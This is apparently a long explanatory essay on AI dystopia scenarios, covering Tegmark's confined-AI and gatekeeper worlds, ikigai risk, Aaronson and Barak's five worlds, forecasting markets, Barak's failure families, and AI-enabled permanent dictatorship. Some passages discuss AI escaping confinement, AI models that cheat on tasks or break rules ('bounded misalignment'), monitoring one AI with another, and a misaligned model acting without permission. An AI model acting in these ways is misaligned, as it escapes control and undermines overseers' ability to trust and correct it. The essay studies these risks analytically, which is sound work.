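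The team keeps Prometheus on computers with no internet connection. The team first makes money by using simpler programs, written by Prometheus, to do small online jobs such as transcribing audio. Each program runs inside a simulated computer that lets one audio file in and one text file out, and then erases its memory. Once this business reaches its limit of about a million dollars a day, the team considers selling computer games, which it expects to bring in $10 billion before long. It drops the plan because a game needs full access to the player's machine, and Prometheus might use that access to escape. The team instead makes animated films, which earn over $100 million a day within three months.

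Keeping the AI confined costs the team money in this story, and a greedier or more desperate group might have sold the games. The members are idealists who want to help humanity, but they answer to nobody outside the company and hide their work from governments.

The main reason to fear this scenario is that its outcome depends on the captors' character. In Wiblin and Harris's podcast *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (2022), Tegmark asked listeners to imagine their least favourite political leader controlling the organisation with the best AI, and gradually the whole planet. If its captors answered to a working democracy, an enslaved god would not be a dystopia for humans, but control by a few people would concentrate power.

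The confined AI's welfare may matter too. In *Life 3.0* (2017), a Future of Life Institute podcast about the book, Tegmark said that a helper robot would presumably be in a very different ethical position if you knew it was conscious. If the confined AI can suffer, everyone in this world lives off a slave, and many outsiders would call that a terrible society even if every human were free and rich.

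### Gatekeeper and 1984

The gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent the creation of another one while otherwise interfering as little as possible. People live among cyborgs and helper robots of slightly less than human intelligence, and the definition allows them to govern themselves however they like. They are also safe from a takeover by any later AI, but technological progress stops for good at a level the gatekeeper can tolerate. People would keep dying of any disease that could be cured only with the help of a second superintelligence.

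Few people living under the gatekeeper would notice a dystopia from day to day. Someone might still call it one because nobody could ever lift the gatekeeper's limit, even after humanity had spent ten thousand years becoming wiser. In Bostrom's terms, it would probably be permanent stagnation. The scenario is also difficult to achieve in practice because the first superintelligence must have exactly the right goals. Anyone who could ensure that would already have solved much of the problem the gatekeeper is meant to address, and a badly made gatekeeper could turn out to be a conqueror.

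In the *1984* scenario, named after Orwell's novel, humans themselves permanently hold back progress towards superintelligence, through a surveillance state that bans certain kinds of AI research. Humanity survives and the danger of an AI takeover is gone, but people live under constant surveillance, which their rulers may also use for many other purposes. The dystopia is therefore a side effect of successfully preventing a different failure mode.

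The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy shares that state's aim, though not necessarily its methods. In a 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he said of superintelligence: "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban." His reason is that controlling a superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however advanced AI becomes. But a permanent ban has a similar weakness, because a single hidden laboratory could defeat it. The surveillance needed to enforce a ban depends on how easily people could build a superintelligence in secret. Inspectors could focus on data centres if building one required enormous facilities, but they would have to monitor everybody if an ordinary computer were enough.

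In two of Tegmark's futures, humans avoid superintelligence without relying on a police state. In the reversion, people give up the technology, and in the egalitarian utopia, as Innovation Vista explains, they lack the incentive to build it. Both look fragile, since one ambitious group could decide to build superintelligence anyway. The surveillance state is uglier but better able to stop that group, so people who fear superintelligence enough might accept it.

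The state in the 1984 scenario is likely to interfere far more in private life than the gatekeeper. But people can overthrow a human government, while a superintelligent gatekeeper might never fall. Someone who fears cruelty most should therefore prefer the gatekeeper, though the risk of permanent rule may be a reason to prefer the tyranny for those who fear that more.

### The reader survey and the case for hopeful scenarios

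Tegmark also asked the public which of the twelve worlds they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) contains answers from the first 14,866 respondents. Other questions covered whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious and whether life should spread into space.

The sample is large but self-selected. Anyone online could take part, and the survey accompanied the book, so people already interested in AI were probably overrepresented. The scenarios' names may also have influenced the answers. Two include the word "utopia" and another is called "1984", after Orwell's dystopian novel. The Government Office for Science tells workshop leaders to avoid names like these. Asking people which world is best also doesn't show which of the others they would find intolerable. Someone who picks the egalitarian utopia might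 still be willing to live under a gatekeeper.

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, an October 2025 poll of US adults, found that three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development. However, people who share this view on policy could want very different futures.

Tegmark enjoyed inventing the scenarios, but he noticed how readily people become gloomy when they imagine the future. He told Science Friday that nearly every film about the future is a dystopia. When students come to him for career advice, he asks where they want to be in ten years, and a student who could only list cancer and traffic accidents would have a terrible plan. He thinks societies make the same mistake when they list dangers without choosing a goal to work towards.

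Describing an attractive future raised questions that Tegmark did not think he could answer alone. There is no consensus on whose goals a powerful AI should serve, and people with every material comfort can still be unhappy. He told Wiblin and Harris that knowing how to train a neural network gives nobody special insight into what makes people happy, so he wanted everyone to join the discussion. Wiblin found that this part of the book divided online reviewers more than any other, and some dismissed it as idle speculation.

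### Ikigai risk

People could still have nothing worth doing even if an AI provided everything they needed, treated them well, and ruled without anyone objecting. Yampolskiy and Soenke Ziesche, an independent researcher, call this danger ikigai risk, or i-risk, after a Japanese word for a reason or purpose to live. They brought the idea into AI ethics in *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI* and developed it in *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, which they wrote soon after the launch of ChatGPT.

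An i-risk scenario is one in which many people have no ikigai. Ziesche and Yampolskiy list it alongside existential risk, which they equate with extinction, and suffering risk, in which people suffer severely and continuously. In Ikigai Tribe's *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche*, Ziesche says he coined the term because being alive and free of suffering is not enough without a purpose.

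Ikigai covers both the feeling that life is worth living and the activities that produce it, and AI threatens the activities. Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect the greatest losses among people whose work is their purpose, and they think generative AI extends the threat from routine jobs to writing, composing and design. A novelist who lost her income could still write in her spare time, but she might be frustrated that a machine produced better novels much faster. They suggest suicide, drug addiction and extreme social withdrawal as possible indicators, but give no figures.

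This probably overstates how much purpose depends on being the best. People still play chess, decades after a computer beat the world champion. Ziesche and Yampolskiy count walking in nature and looking after a pet as sources of ikigai, and these would not become pointless if a machine could do them faster. Tegmark observes that jobs provide income, purpose and social connection, but that people can get all of these without a job. He gives the example of children, who are often very happy without ever having had one. However, children usually expect to be useful one day.

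Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose more AI as the remedy. AI systems would study each person and create a virtual world to suit them, where doctors could treat simulated patients, linguists could learn newly invented languages and teachers could instruct simulated pupils. The systems would keep adjusting these activities and praise people for how they did them.

Such worlds might well satisfy someone who loves learning, but they are less promising for someone who wants to be needed. One questionnaire that Ziesche and Yampolskiy cite measures ikigai with nine statements, including "I feel that I am contributing to someone or to society". A doctor whose patients feel nothing could agree with that statement only by deceiving herself. If the patients did have feelings, she could really help them, but somebody would have made them ill to give her something to do. Ziesche and Yampolskiy accept that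 sentient characters would have moral claims and must not be harmed, which seems to rule out the most convincing version of their remedy.

Whether ikigai risk counts as dystopia depends on the kind of society it occurs in. Aimlessness could spread under a benevolent dictator, in a zoo or in a free democracy that shared its wealth fairly. The democracy could respond by reserving some work for humans or by limiting what AI does, and people might learn to live differently after an unhappy generation or two. Those generations would be living in a dystopia on the broadest definition, but not on stricter ones, because they could still change course. The case for calling it dystopia is much stronger when an AI controls the society and keeps people occupied with tasks and praise it designed, because they might never work out what was missing and could do nothing about it if they did.

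## Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, and Barak's revision

Most of Tegmark's dystopias involve a superintelligence, or a state that exists to prevent one. In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak (2023) describe a dystopia with neither. AI matters about as much as the steam engine or the computer did, and people still use it as a tool, but it clearly makes the world worse.

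Aaronson and Barak borrowed the format from a 1995 essay in which the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds. Each world corresponds to different answers to open questions about cryptography and about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. His worlds exclude each other, and since they depend on mathematics, we have always lived in one of them without knowing which. The future of AI also depends on discoveries, laws and politics, so Aaronson and Barak allow that humanity could end up in a mixture of their worlds, move from one to another, or arrive somewhere they did not describe. They deliberately chose extreme cases and gave no probabilities.

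### Three questions and five worlds

The five worlds are the endpoints of a decision tree. The first question is whether AI fizzles, meaning that progress soon stalls. If it doesn't, the next question is whether civilisation recognisably continues. On either branch, the last question is whether the result is good.

| World | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | Is it good? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
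| AI-Fizzle | The tree does not ask | The tree does not ask | AI disappoints, as nuclear power did |
| Futurama | Yes | Yes | AI tools bring a new industrial revolution, and most people gain |
| AI-Dystopia | Yes | No | Similar tools bring surveillance, lost jobs and obedience |
| Singularia | No | Yes | Self-improving AI systems look after humanity like kind gods |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | Self-improving AI systems cause human extinction |

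In AI-Fizzle, AI still raises productivity and replaces some workers, but people remain more reliable and use less energy in most jobs. In Futurama, AI does much of what human experts do at a small fraction of the cost. People get used to this and feel no more inferior to AI than to a car that can outrun them. AI helps reduce poverty and widens access to medicine and education. It sometimes causes harm, mostly because somebody was careless or malicious.

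In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI no longer needs human data, hardware or energy to improve, and Aaronson and Barak compare it to an alien civilisation or a new species. Paperclipalypse is named after a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such an AI could kill humans as a side effect of pursuing its goal, without hating anyone.

In this tree, if civilisation becomes unrecognisable and the result is bad, everyone dies. This leaves out Tegmark's zookeeper and a superintelligence that enforces one person's narrow values on a living population. A commenter on the essay, signing as Christopher, pointed out the omission and proposed a world called "Suffocalypse", in which AI cares enough about humans to keep them alive but not enough about what they want, and perhaps keeps them drugged in tiny cages. The tree also counts Singularia as good, though Sparrow would call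 it a dystopia because its people have unlimited abundance but no power over the gods who provide it.

### AI-Dystopia

Aaronson and Barak list four changes for the worse. Governments and private companies watch people on a much larger scale. Huge numbers of people lose their jobs while a tiny elite grows rich. AI entrenches society's existing inequalities and biases. Humans lose the ability to refuse or subvert orders, which the essay calls "a central tool against oppression".

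The loss of refusal is less familiar than the other three. Every government needs people to carry out its orders, and those people can resist. A clerk can lose a file, and a police officer can warn a family the night before a raid. An AI system that does their work will follow the order as given. A cheap, dependable system would have this effect even if it were not especially clever.

AI-Dystopia, as described, need not be permanent. Voters could in principle break up the companies, restrict the cameras and tax the elite, and the essay explicitly allows for movement between worlds. The category is therefore much broader than Ord's unrecoverable dystopia. Of its features, the loss of people's ability to refuse orders most directly affects how long such a world would last, because a ruler who no longer needs clerks and soldiers to cooperate is harder to remove.

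According to the essay, AI-Dystopia rests on technical assumptions similar to those of Futurama. The same models could run on the same chips in both worlds, which would differ in who owns the systems, what the law lets them do and who gets the money. Singularia and Paperclipalypse differ in whether the AI systems themselves treat humans well. This distinction is probably the essay's most useful idea, because it implies that engineers could solve alignment completely and still do little to prevent AI-Dystopia. A commenter named Matt thought it also explained why people who worry about AI agree on so little. In his view, one camp is trying to get Futurama instead of AI-Dystopia, the other Singularia instead of Paperclipalypse, and each assumes its own branch of the tree.

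Aaronson and Barak also claim that some people could call the same future Futurama that others call AI-Dystopia. They compare this to how people judge the present. Some point to the billions whom modern technology has lifted out of poverty, while others look at the remaining inequality and suffering and see a "neoliberal capitalist dystopia".

In the comments, one reader described two versions of AI-Dystopia. In the first, fake images and propaganda destroy trust in science and government until democracies can no longer act. In the second, governments use AI to censor opponents and give every citizen a social credit score. The reader thought people on the left mostly feared the first and people on the right the second, and that governments might use fear of the first as a pretext for creating the second. Aaronson then called AI-Dystopia the most politically loaded of the five worlds and added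 that people can load it in opposite directions. He suspected that many such scenarios contain a hidden claim that society is already a dystopia because the wrong people hold power, and that AI would give them more of it.

This is persuasive about jobs and inequality, where people can agree on the facts and weigh them differently, but less so about surveillance and refusing orders. Whether a court can stop the police from reading private messages and whether an official can refuse an order without losing her freedom are matters of fact. People who agreed on those facts might still disagree about whether the country was a good place to live, but they would have much less room to disagree about whether its citizens could change it.

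### Regulation in each world

Aaronson and Barak think the right regulation depends heavily on which world is coming. In AI-Fizzle, regulation hardly matters. In Futurama, it is meant to ensure that people use AI more for good than for harm, and to stop the world from sliding into AI-Dystopia. To prevent that, they want antitrust rules and open science, so that a few companies or governments cannot collect all the power. Regulators would do more to spread the development of AI than to restrict it.

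They would still impose some limits. AI might have to pass trials before mass release, as drugs do, and developers might hold back some systems for a time, as security researchers do with newly discovered flaws. But most of the effort against criminals and hostile states would go into defence, for example by using AI to strengthen computer systems against AI-assisted hackers. This approach is modelled on cryptography. Criminals use it too, but most academic experts think keeping it from ordinary citizens would do more harm than good.

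If Singularia were certain, regulation would be unnecessary, except perhaps to speed things up. If Paperclipalypse were likely, almost any regulation might be futile. Ordinary rules could delay extinction by perhaps a few years, and only something as drastic as a worldwide ban backed by military force might prevent it. Aaronson and Barak conclude that one might want to focus on the other worlds "for methodological reasons alone", however likely extinction is.

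One reader, Bruno, objected that a few years would be a gigantic win. Parents of a terminally ill child would agree. Another reader, Jisk, made the more damaging objection that if self-improving AI is on the way, antitrust law and open science are close to the worst possible policies, because they would keep many developers closely matched and push each of them to skip safety checks. Aaronson agreed that different beliefs about AI can justify opposite rules. This was a central reason he wanted the world to regulate AI slowly and cautiously, and he said he did not yet understand enough to support any particular regime.

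Jisk's objection seems to defeat the methodological argument. It makes sense to ignore a danger that no policy can affect, but open science is a policy, and if it could bring Paperclipalypse closer, anyone who recommends it needs a view on how likely that world is.

### The cases between the worlds

Daniel Paleka, a reader, made the most pointed criticism of the scheme. He argued that Aaronson and Barak had sorted futures by outcome, picked a typical example of each, and made sure the examples were far apart, which makes the categories look well separated when they may not be. Two worlds that differ in only one person's decision could still end very differently. He also complained that a list of outcomes gives people nothing to act on. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Five worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, one participant repeated the criticism and added that the essay did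 not live up to the comparison with Impagliazzo. Another defended the essay as an important contribution for its time because it laid out the extreme cases more clearly.

Paleka's point about small differences fits Futurama and AI-Dystopia particularly well. If both worlds have the same technology, a close election or a single court ruling might determine which one comes about. His complaint about usefulness goes too far, since the essay does draw policies from each world. But policymakers have to choose before they know which world they are in.

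Aaronson accepted in the comments that the worlds are points on a continuum. He wrote that a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively Singularia, and a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia is effectively Paperclipalypse. A reader replied that the two bad worlds might feel alike to people without power but would take completely different measures to prevent. The reader's position is stronger, because survivors of a dictatorship have some chance of a better life later, and calling both worlds effectively the same hides that.

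Several readers proposed intermediate cases. In one, called "Autocapitalism", AI agents found and run companies that pursue profit more ruthlessly than human managers would. The companies exhaust natural resources and divide society, and there is nobody to send to jail. Malcolm S said the list lacked a future in which civilisation changes dramatically and people disagree about whether the change is good. Aaronson answered that the essay already mentions a future whose value depends on whom you ask. Malcolm replied that this covered only moderate change. He charted the five worlds by the amount of change and how good or bad it was, and none of them combined enormous change with mixed value.

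Aaronson (2024) came closer to filling that gap in a talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. He described a future in which AI far surpasses humans but never treats them as humans have treated chimpanzees. The AI might change human life as much as the last 20,000 years did, in ways that could be "incredibly good, or incredibly bad, or both depending on who you ask". He still used the same decision tree, which has no branch for an outcome that is both.

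### What forecasters make of the worlds

Shortly after the essay appeared, a reader from the forecasting site Metaculus suggested that Aaronson and Barak promise to vote one day on which world had come about, so that forecasters could predict the vote. Aaronson declined. Barak suggested changes in world GDP as a possible test. Growth figures might distinguish a fizzle from an industrial revolution, and an industrial revolution from something stranger, but they would not distinguish Futurama from AI-Dystopia, since the economy could grow equally fast in both.

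Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) went ahead without a promised vote and is due to resolve at the start of 2050. In mid-2025, with 245 forecasters, AI-Dystopia stood at 24.4% and 26.3% on two copies of the question. Futurama led with about 30%, and Singularia had 18% to 19%. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* had AI-Dystopia at only 9% in December 2025. A separate Manifold market, *Which AI future will we get?*, also had dystopia at 9% but showed a much higher probability of extinction. The table gives the shares for all five worlds, with the Metaculus column from a slightly earlier date.

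| World | Metaculus, 230 forecasters | Manifold, 77 traders | *Which AI future will we get?*, 69 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |

If AI does not fizzle and civilisation recognisably continues, the Metaculus figures imply a 48% chance of AI-Dystopia rather than the good version (24.7 divided by 51.8, the combined figure for the two worlds). Both Manifold markets imply 20%.

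Neither number supports strong conclusions, because someone has to judge whether the world turned out well. Manifold's main market will resolve according to its moderators' opinions. A forecaster who expects a rich, unequal and heavily watched society could reasonably bet on Futurama or on AI-Dystopia, depending on how she thinks the moderators will see it. Moderators living in a severe dystopia might also be afraid to call it one. The other market's creator describes it as much as an opinion poll as a prediction market, and plans to use its own probabilities as a guide to resolving it. Traders there can therefore improve their chances of winning by pushing up the price of the outcome they bet on.

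The closing dates are another problem. Prediction markets work because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it, but both Manifold markets close in 2150, so nobody trading today can expect to collect. According to the main market's description, even 2050 is too late for bets made for profit. When someone asked why anyone would buy, another user answered that the perceived probability might rise, which makes buying a bet on other traders' opinions.

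With so few traders, prices also jump around. In earlier copies of *Which AI future will we get?*, AI-Dystopia stood at 31% with 44 traders, 9% with 51 and 18% with 55. AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% as the number of traders rose from 51 to 55. It is hard to think of any AI news that would justify such a fall, and one confident trader could easily have caused it.

Metaculus has more forecasters, but its figures are inconsistent too. In *Mantic Monday 1/29/24*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) noticed that it gave Paperclipalypse an 11% chance by 2050, while a separate question gave human extinction by 2100 only 1.5%. He guessed that different people were answering the two questions. The figures are best treated as a poll of people who enjoy forecasting, and they mainly show that these people disagree.

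### Barak's five families of failure

Barak returned to the subject alone in July 2026 with *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026). He asks readers to imagine that in the next decade or so the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, then works backwards to possible causes. The year in the title is only illustrative. Barak works at OpenAI and is a professor at Harvard, and he says his opinions represent neither. Aaronson was working part-time at OpenAI when they wrote their joint essay.

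Barak groups the causes into five families, which can overlap:

- Catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI for devastating cyberattacks or for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems disempower humans or cause them mass harm.
- Concentration of power among a few humans, either because extreme inequality leaves most people in a permanent underclass or because someone uses AI to turn a democracy into an authoritarian state.
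- A geopolitical shift, in which AI helps authoritarian countries to dominate democratic ones.
- A "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine and no single event or cause is to blame.

Barak calls none of these dystopia. Most of what AI-Dystopia covered now falls under concentration of power, whose economic and political sides he treats separately. He doubts that a permanent underclass could last in a working democracy, because voters in both American parties already dislike AI and would force the government to respond. He is much more worried that democracy will fail. American law does not anticipate what AI can do in mass surveillance or automated decisions, and Congress and the courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. The loss of people who can refuse orders comes up again in his phrase "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", which describes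 AI tax officials who would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when the government orders them to pursue its opponents.

The 2023 joint essay described where the world might end up, while Barak now asks how it gets there. He also no longer uses worlds that are far apart from one another, which answers part of Paleka's criticism. Misuse, which was a side issue within Futurama, now has its own family. Barak's new question leaves no place for a fizzle, and one of Aaronson's reasons for taking a fizzle seriously has weakened. Aaronson had thought that AI might never get beyond recombining ideas from the internet, but Barak points to an OpenAI model that has since refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry.

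Barak also now addresses the danger from misaligned AI, which he had earlier set aside on methodological grounds. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat on a task or break a sensible rule to finish it, but mostly do not pretend to do it while secretly pursuing a goal of their own. If so, one AI system can monitor another without the two conspiring. He offers this as an impression, without a precise definition or a proof. He accepts that secret scheming could emerge in more capable models, but expects careful monitoring to give some warning.

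The most interesting change concerns Singularia, the world ruled by benevolent AI gods, which the 2023 tree classed as a good ending. Barak now writes that a future controlled by AI or by a small unelected group is not a good one, even if everybody is well off, and that "AI should serve humanity, not lead it." He may always have thought this, since the joint essay sketched Singularia without recommending it. But on his present view, which is close to Sparrow's, Singularia should be classed as a bad ending.

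### Control and distribution

Barak separates the families partly because a remedy for one can worsen another. He arranges remedies along an axis from control to distribution. Control means restricting who can use the best models, publish research on them or release them for anyone to copy. Distribution means giving many people access and making the use of AI inside governments and laboratories more transparent. Fear of a terrorist with a virus pushes policy towards control, while fear of a dictator pushes it towards distribution. The new essay is now organised around the disagreement between Aaronson and Jisk.

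Barak leans towards distribution, with narrow restrictions against specific, measurable risks, though he thinks neither extreme would work. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because it makes flaws cheap to fix and lets a small hospital afford round-the-clock protection. He is less sure about biological weapons. He would have models refuse dangerous questions about them, but only to allow time for better defences, such as early detection of viruses and screening of DNA orders, because freely available models will eventually provide the same information.

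He applies similar reasoning to a pause in AI development. He thinks the best argument for one is that it would let safety research catch up. But verifying a pause might require giving inspectors such intrusive powers that it would create a new concentration of power, and the companies that were ahead when the pause began might stay ahead. He still wants a verified pause to be an option, and he was pleasantly surprised that the plan in *AI 2040* includes full transparency of research and wide access to AI.

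One proposal for resisting a would-be authoritarian government is to train AI systems to refuse to take part in a power grab, which would restore something like a clerk's ability to obstruct an order by losing the file. Barak thinks relying on this is doomed to fail, because a human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, whereas an AI system in a classified facility has only the information its users give it, which may not reveal what it is part of. He also considers it undemocratic for a company to build machines that decide when to defy a government. He would rather give courts, legislators, journalists and citizens strong AI of their own. An AI monitor could read millions of documents, and its operators could then erase its memory, so it might safely be given secrets that no human inspector would be allowed to see.

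This plan is reasonable for a country whose institutions still work. It is weaker where they are already failing, because a government that wants to escape oversight can refuse to let the monitors in. An AI that refused to obey might then be the only obstacle left. Barak may still be right to object to such AIs, but ruling them out could remove that obstacle in the situation he fears most.

Barak's arguments for wide access suit OpenAI, which sells that access. That does not make them wrong, and he made the same case for spreading AI in 2023. But OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the parts that rest on his own judgement, such as his belief that developers can make powerful models safe enough for the public. He argues that a model reliable enough for the military, or for training its own successor, should be reliable enough for everyone else. Someone more cautious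 could use the same reasoning to conclude that the model should not yet do any of those jobs.

### A hot mess, step by step

If AGI does turn out badly, Barak guesses that the cause will be a hot mess. He compares it to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict. Underlying tensions and one immediate trigger were enough. He gives a rough outline of how something similar could happen with AI:

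1. Many people lose their jobs and blame AI, fairly or not, and public opinion turns against it.
2. The backlash slows the construction of data centres, and computing power becomes scarce.
3. AI companies save what they have for their most profitable clients, which widens the gap between the "compute rich" and the "compute poor".
4. A terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic.
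5. The American government panics and withholds all new models from the general public. It also wants the computing power for itself.
6. The best models now run only inside the laboratories, where they help to build better AI, and in national security.
7. Rumours spread about how powerful these models are. Once or twice the public learns more because a misaligned model has acted in the outside world without permission.
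8. China stops releasing open models and begins a secret programme of its own.
9. Each side races out of fear of the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the hydrogen bomb.
10. One side comes to believe that it has a large but temporary lead, and is tempted to strike first.

Weaker forms of the other families also appear in the sequence. The terrorist attack is misuse, the unauthorised actions are misalignment, and the scarcity of computing power concentrates advantages in a few hands. None of these alone would have ruined the world. The sequence could also have been interrupted at many points. For example, a government that supported displaced workers early might have avoided the backlash, and the two powers could have agreed to inspections before their programmes became secret.

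The story stops at the temptation to strike and leaves the outcome open. A war might kill nearly everyone, or it might leave a victor with unrivalled AI and no reason to give up its emergency powers. A hot mess is therefore a pathway that could lead to dystopia or to other outcomes.

The example also favours Barak's side of the argument about control, because the government's decision to withhold new models sends the race underground. In an equally coherent story, the government could leave the models available and a second group could use a better one to kill far more people. Barak's version shows how a restriction could backfire, but it is not evidence that restrictions backfire more often than openness does.

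Barak's guess that a hot mess is the most likely bad ending is hard to test. He calls this family of scenarios a catch-all that combines "none of the above" and "all of the above", and any category that broad will have a high probability. Historians still argue about whether the First World War had one main cause, and some would surely attribute an AI disaster to a single cause even if Barak considered it a hot mess. The guess applies only if things go badly, and Barak, who calls himself an optimist, thinks it more likely than not that the years from 2030 onwards will be very good for humanity.

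## Permanent dictatorship sustained by AI

Barak most fears a government that uses AI to escape oversight. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom and Ord define it, depends on how long the government lasted. No dictatorship has come close to lasting forever, so anyone who thinks AI could make one permanent needs to explain what ended past dictatorships and why AI would change that.

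### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan tries to explain why the main totalitarian regimes did not last. He calls a regime totalitarian if it uses extreme methods to remake human behaviour, as the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China did. Authoritarian governments, which have more modest aims, have often lasted a long time, but Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China both became much milder after Stalin and Mao died.

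Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is short-lived by nature or whether the world was lucky. He thinks most of the evidence points to luck, though he has few cases to go on. He counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one case because its governments' falls were so closely connected.

Only defeat in war removed the Nazis. Hitler had no serious opposition at home and might have ruled for life if he had listened to his generals, who wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their systems softened only under their successors. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish, which demoralised loyal party members. Gorbachev later lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping moved towards a market economy and let people return to fairly normal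 lives, though the country remained a dictatorship.

Caplan argues that these systems changed because their new leaders were no longer willing to accept the loss of lives and wealth. He rejects the explanation that the systems changed because they did not work, since Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their people starved, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, the new leaders had lost faith partly because freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to have seen those countries themselves.

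A regime can keep such comparisons from weakening its future leaders' belief by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But an isolated regime cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it may eventually fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

This explanation understates the role of ordinary people. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists resistance, along with war and failed succession, among the typical causes of the fall of totalitarian states. Resistance includes soldiers and officials refusing orders, which AI might make much less effective.

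### What could remove each limit

The table lists the limits in Caplan's account beside the developments he thought could remove them. The last column adds what advanced AI might do.

| What ended or softened regimes | What Caplan thought could remove it | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| A new leader had milder views | Longer lives for leaders, or genetic screening of party members | A system that keeps the founder's goals and never dies |
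| Officials lost faith | Brain scans that detect private doubts, or drugs that make people docile | Officials that are machines and have no private doubts |
| Freer countries did better | A world government, or a world with only totalitarian states | Research and production that depend less on foreign ideas |

Surveillance is missing from the middle column because Caplan doubts it would make such regimes last longer. Cameras help the police find ordinary dissidents, but Stalin's successors kept a whole country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The danger to the system was an official who hid his doubts until he reached the top.

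Caplan feared world government more than any other political development. A totalitarian world state would have no free neighbours to tempt its officials, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid the changes that threaten us". A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as stable, unless some region broke away and became free. Caplan expected unification to come slowly and democratically if it came at all, perhaps because people wanted to act together against global dangers. He warned that the union could be more dangerous than the threats it was meant to prevent.

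Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. On Econlib (2008), he wrote that such a government was probably more likely than most people think. His estimate rises to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number does not fall at all. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most about a 20% chance, since 20% of 25% is 5%. He admits the numbers are guesses, but the 250-fold difference between the two cases shows how heavily his argument depends on whether rival countries survive.

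Even a thousand years is extraordinarily long for a regime to last. A government with a 1% chance of falling each year would have about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving that long. To have an even chance, it would have to get the annual risk below about 0.07%, or below one in a million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. No government has been that stable, so AI would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse, including unforeseen ones.

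### Keeping a ruler's goals unchanged

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper that first appeared in 2022, argue that this is feasible. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but they do not need superintelligence. Their argument has three premises:

- **Preservation:** people could store a detailed set of goals indefinitely without losing any of it.
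- **Enforcement:** an institution run by AI systems could pursue those goals competently and faithfully.
- **Dominance:** if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, nobody on Earth could remove it.

"AGI and Lock-in" concludes that an institution run by AI could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper does not estimate how likely anyone is to build one. Such an institution need not be a dictatorship. The same methods could protect elections or enforce a ban on certain weapons, and an institution could be built so that only a democratic vote could change it.

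Past rulers could leave behind only written instructions and human successors, who were free to reinterpret them. The Bible still influences people, but no one can ask its writers about technologies they never imagined. A ruler could spend years explaining his wishes to an advanced AI system, which his followers could then store and consult about each new problem. If it became possible to copy a human brain into a computer, they could consult a copy of the ruler himself.

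Computers can correct accidental damage to stored data almost perfectly. Suppose each copy of a file independently has a 1% chance of an error at a given position. A majority of three copies would be wrong at that position only about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. If copies are kept in many places, some would also survive any local disaster. Finnveden and colleagues consider the preservation premise solid, and it surely is as a claim about data.

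A perfect copy of an instruction is of limited use if nobody can tell what it requires. A decree that protects "the nation" is hard to interpret after a thousand years of migration, or once most workers are machines. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting several fresh copies of the original system, giving each a different summary of the problem, and letting them debate it. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose an option that was safe if not ideal. It could also prevent such problems by halting philosophical inquiry, or even all technological progress. That would be a terrible policy for a country with competitors, but Caplan's world government could adopt it because it would have none.

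Moral progress could also make a dictatorship harder to sustain. If careful thinking eventually led everyone to the same values, an institution that kept thinking about values could not preserve a tyrant's forever. It would have to stop thinking about them, which a tyranny would probably be willing to do.

### Officials that do not change their minds

The enforcement premise is most relevant to Caplan's problem of officials who lose faith. Human officials always have some desires of their own, such as survival and status. Engineers might be able to design AI systems that care much more single-mindedly about the institution's goals, and could test them in simulated crises before trusting them with real ones.

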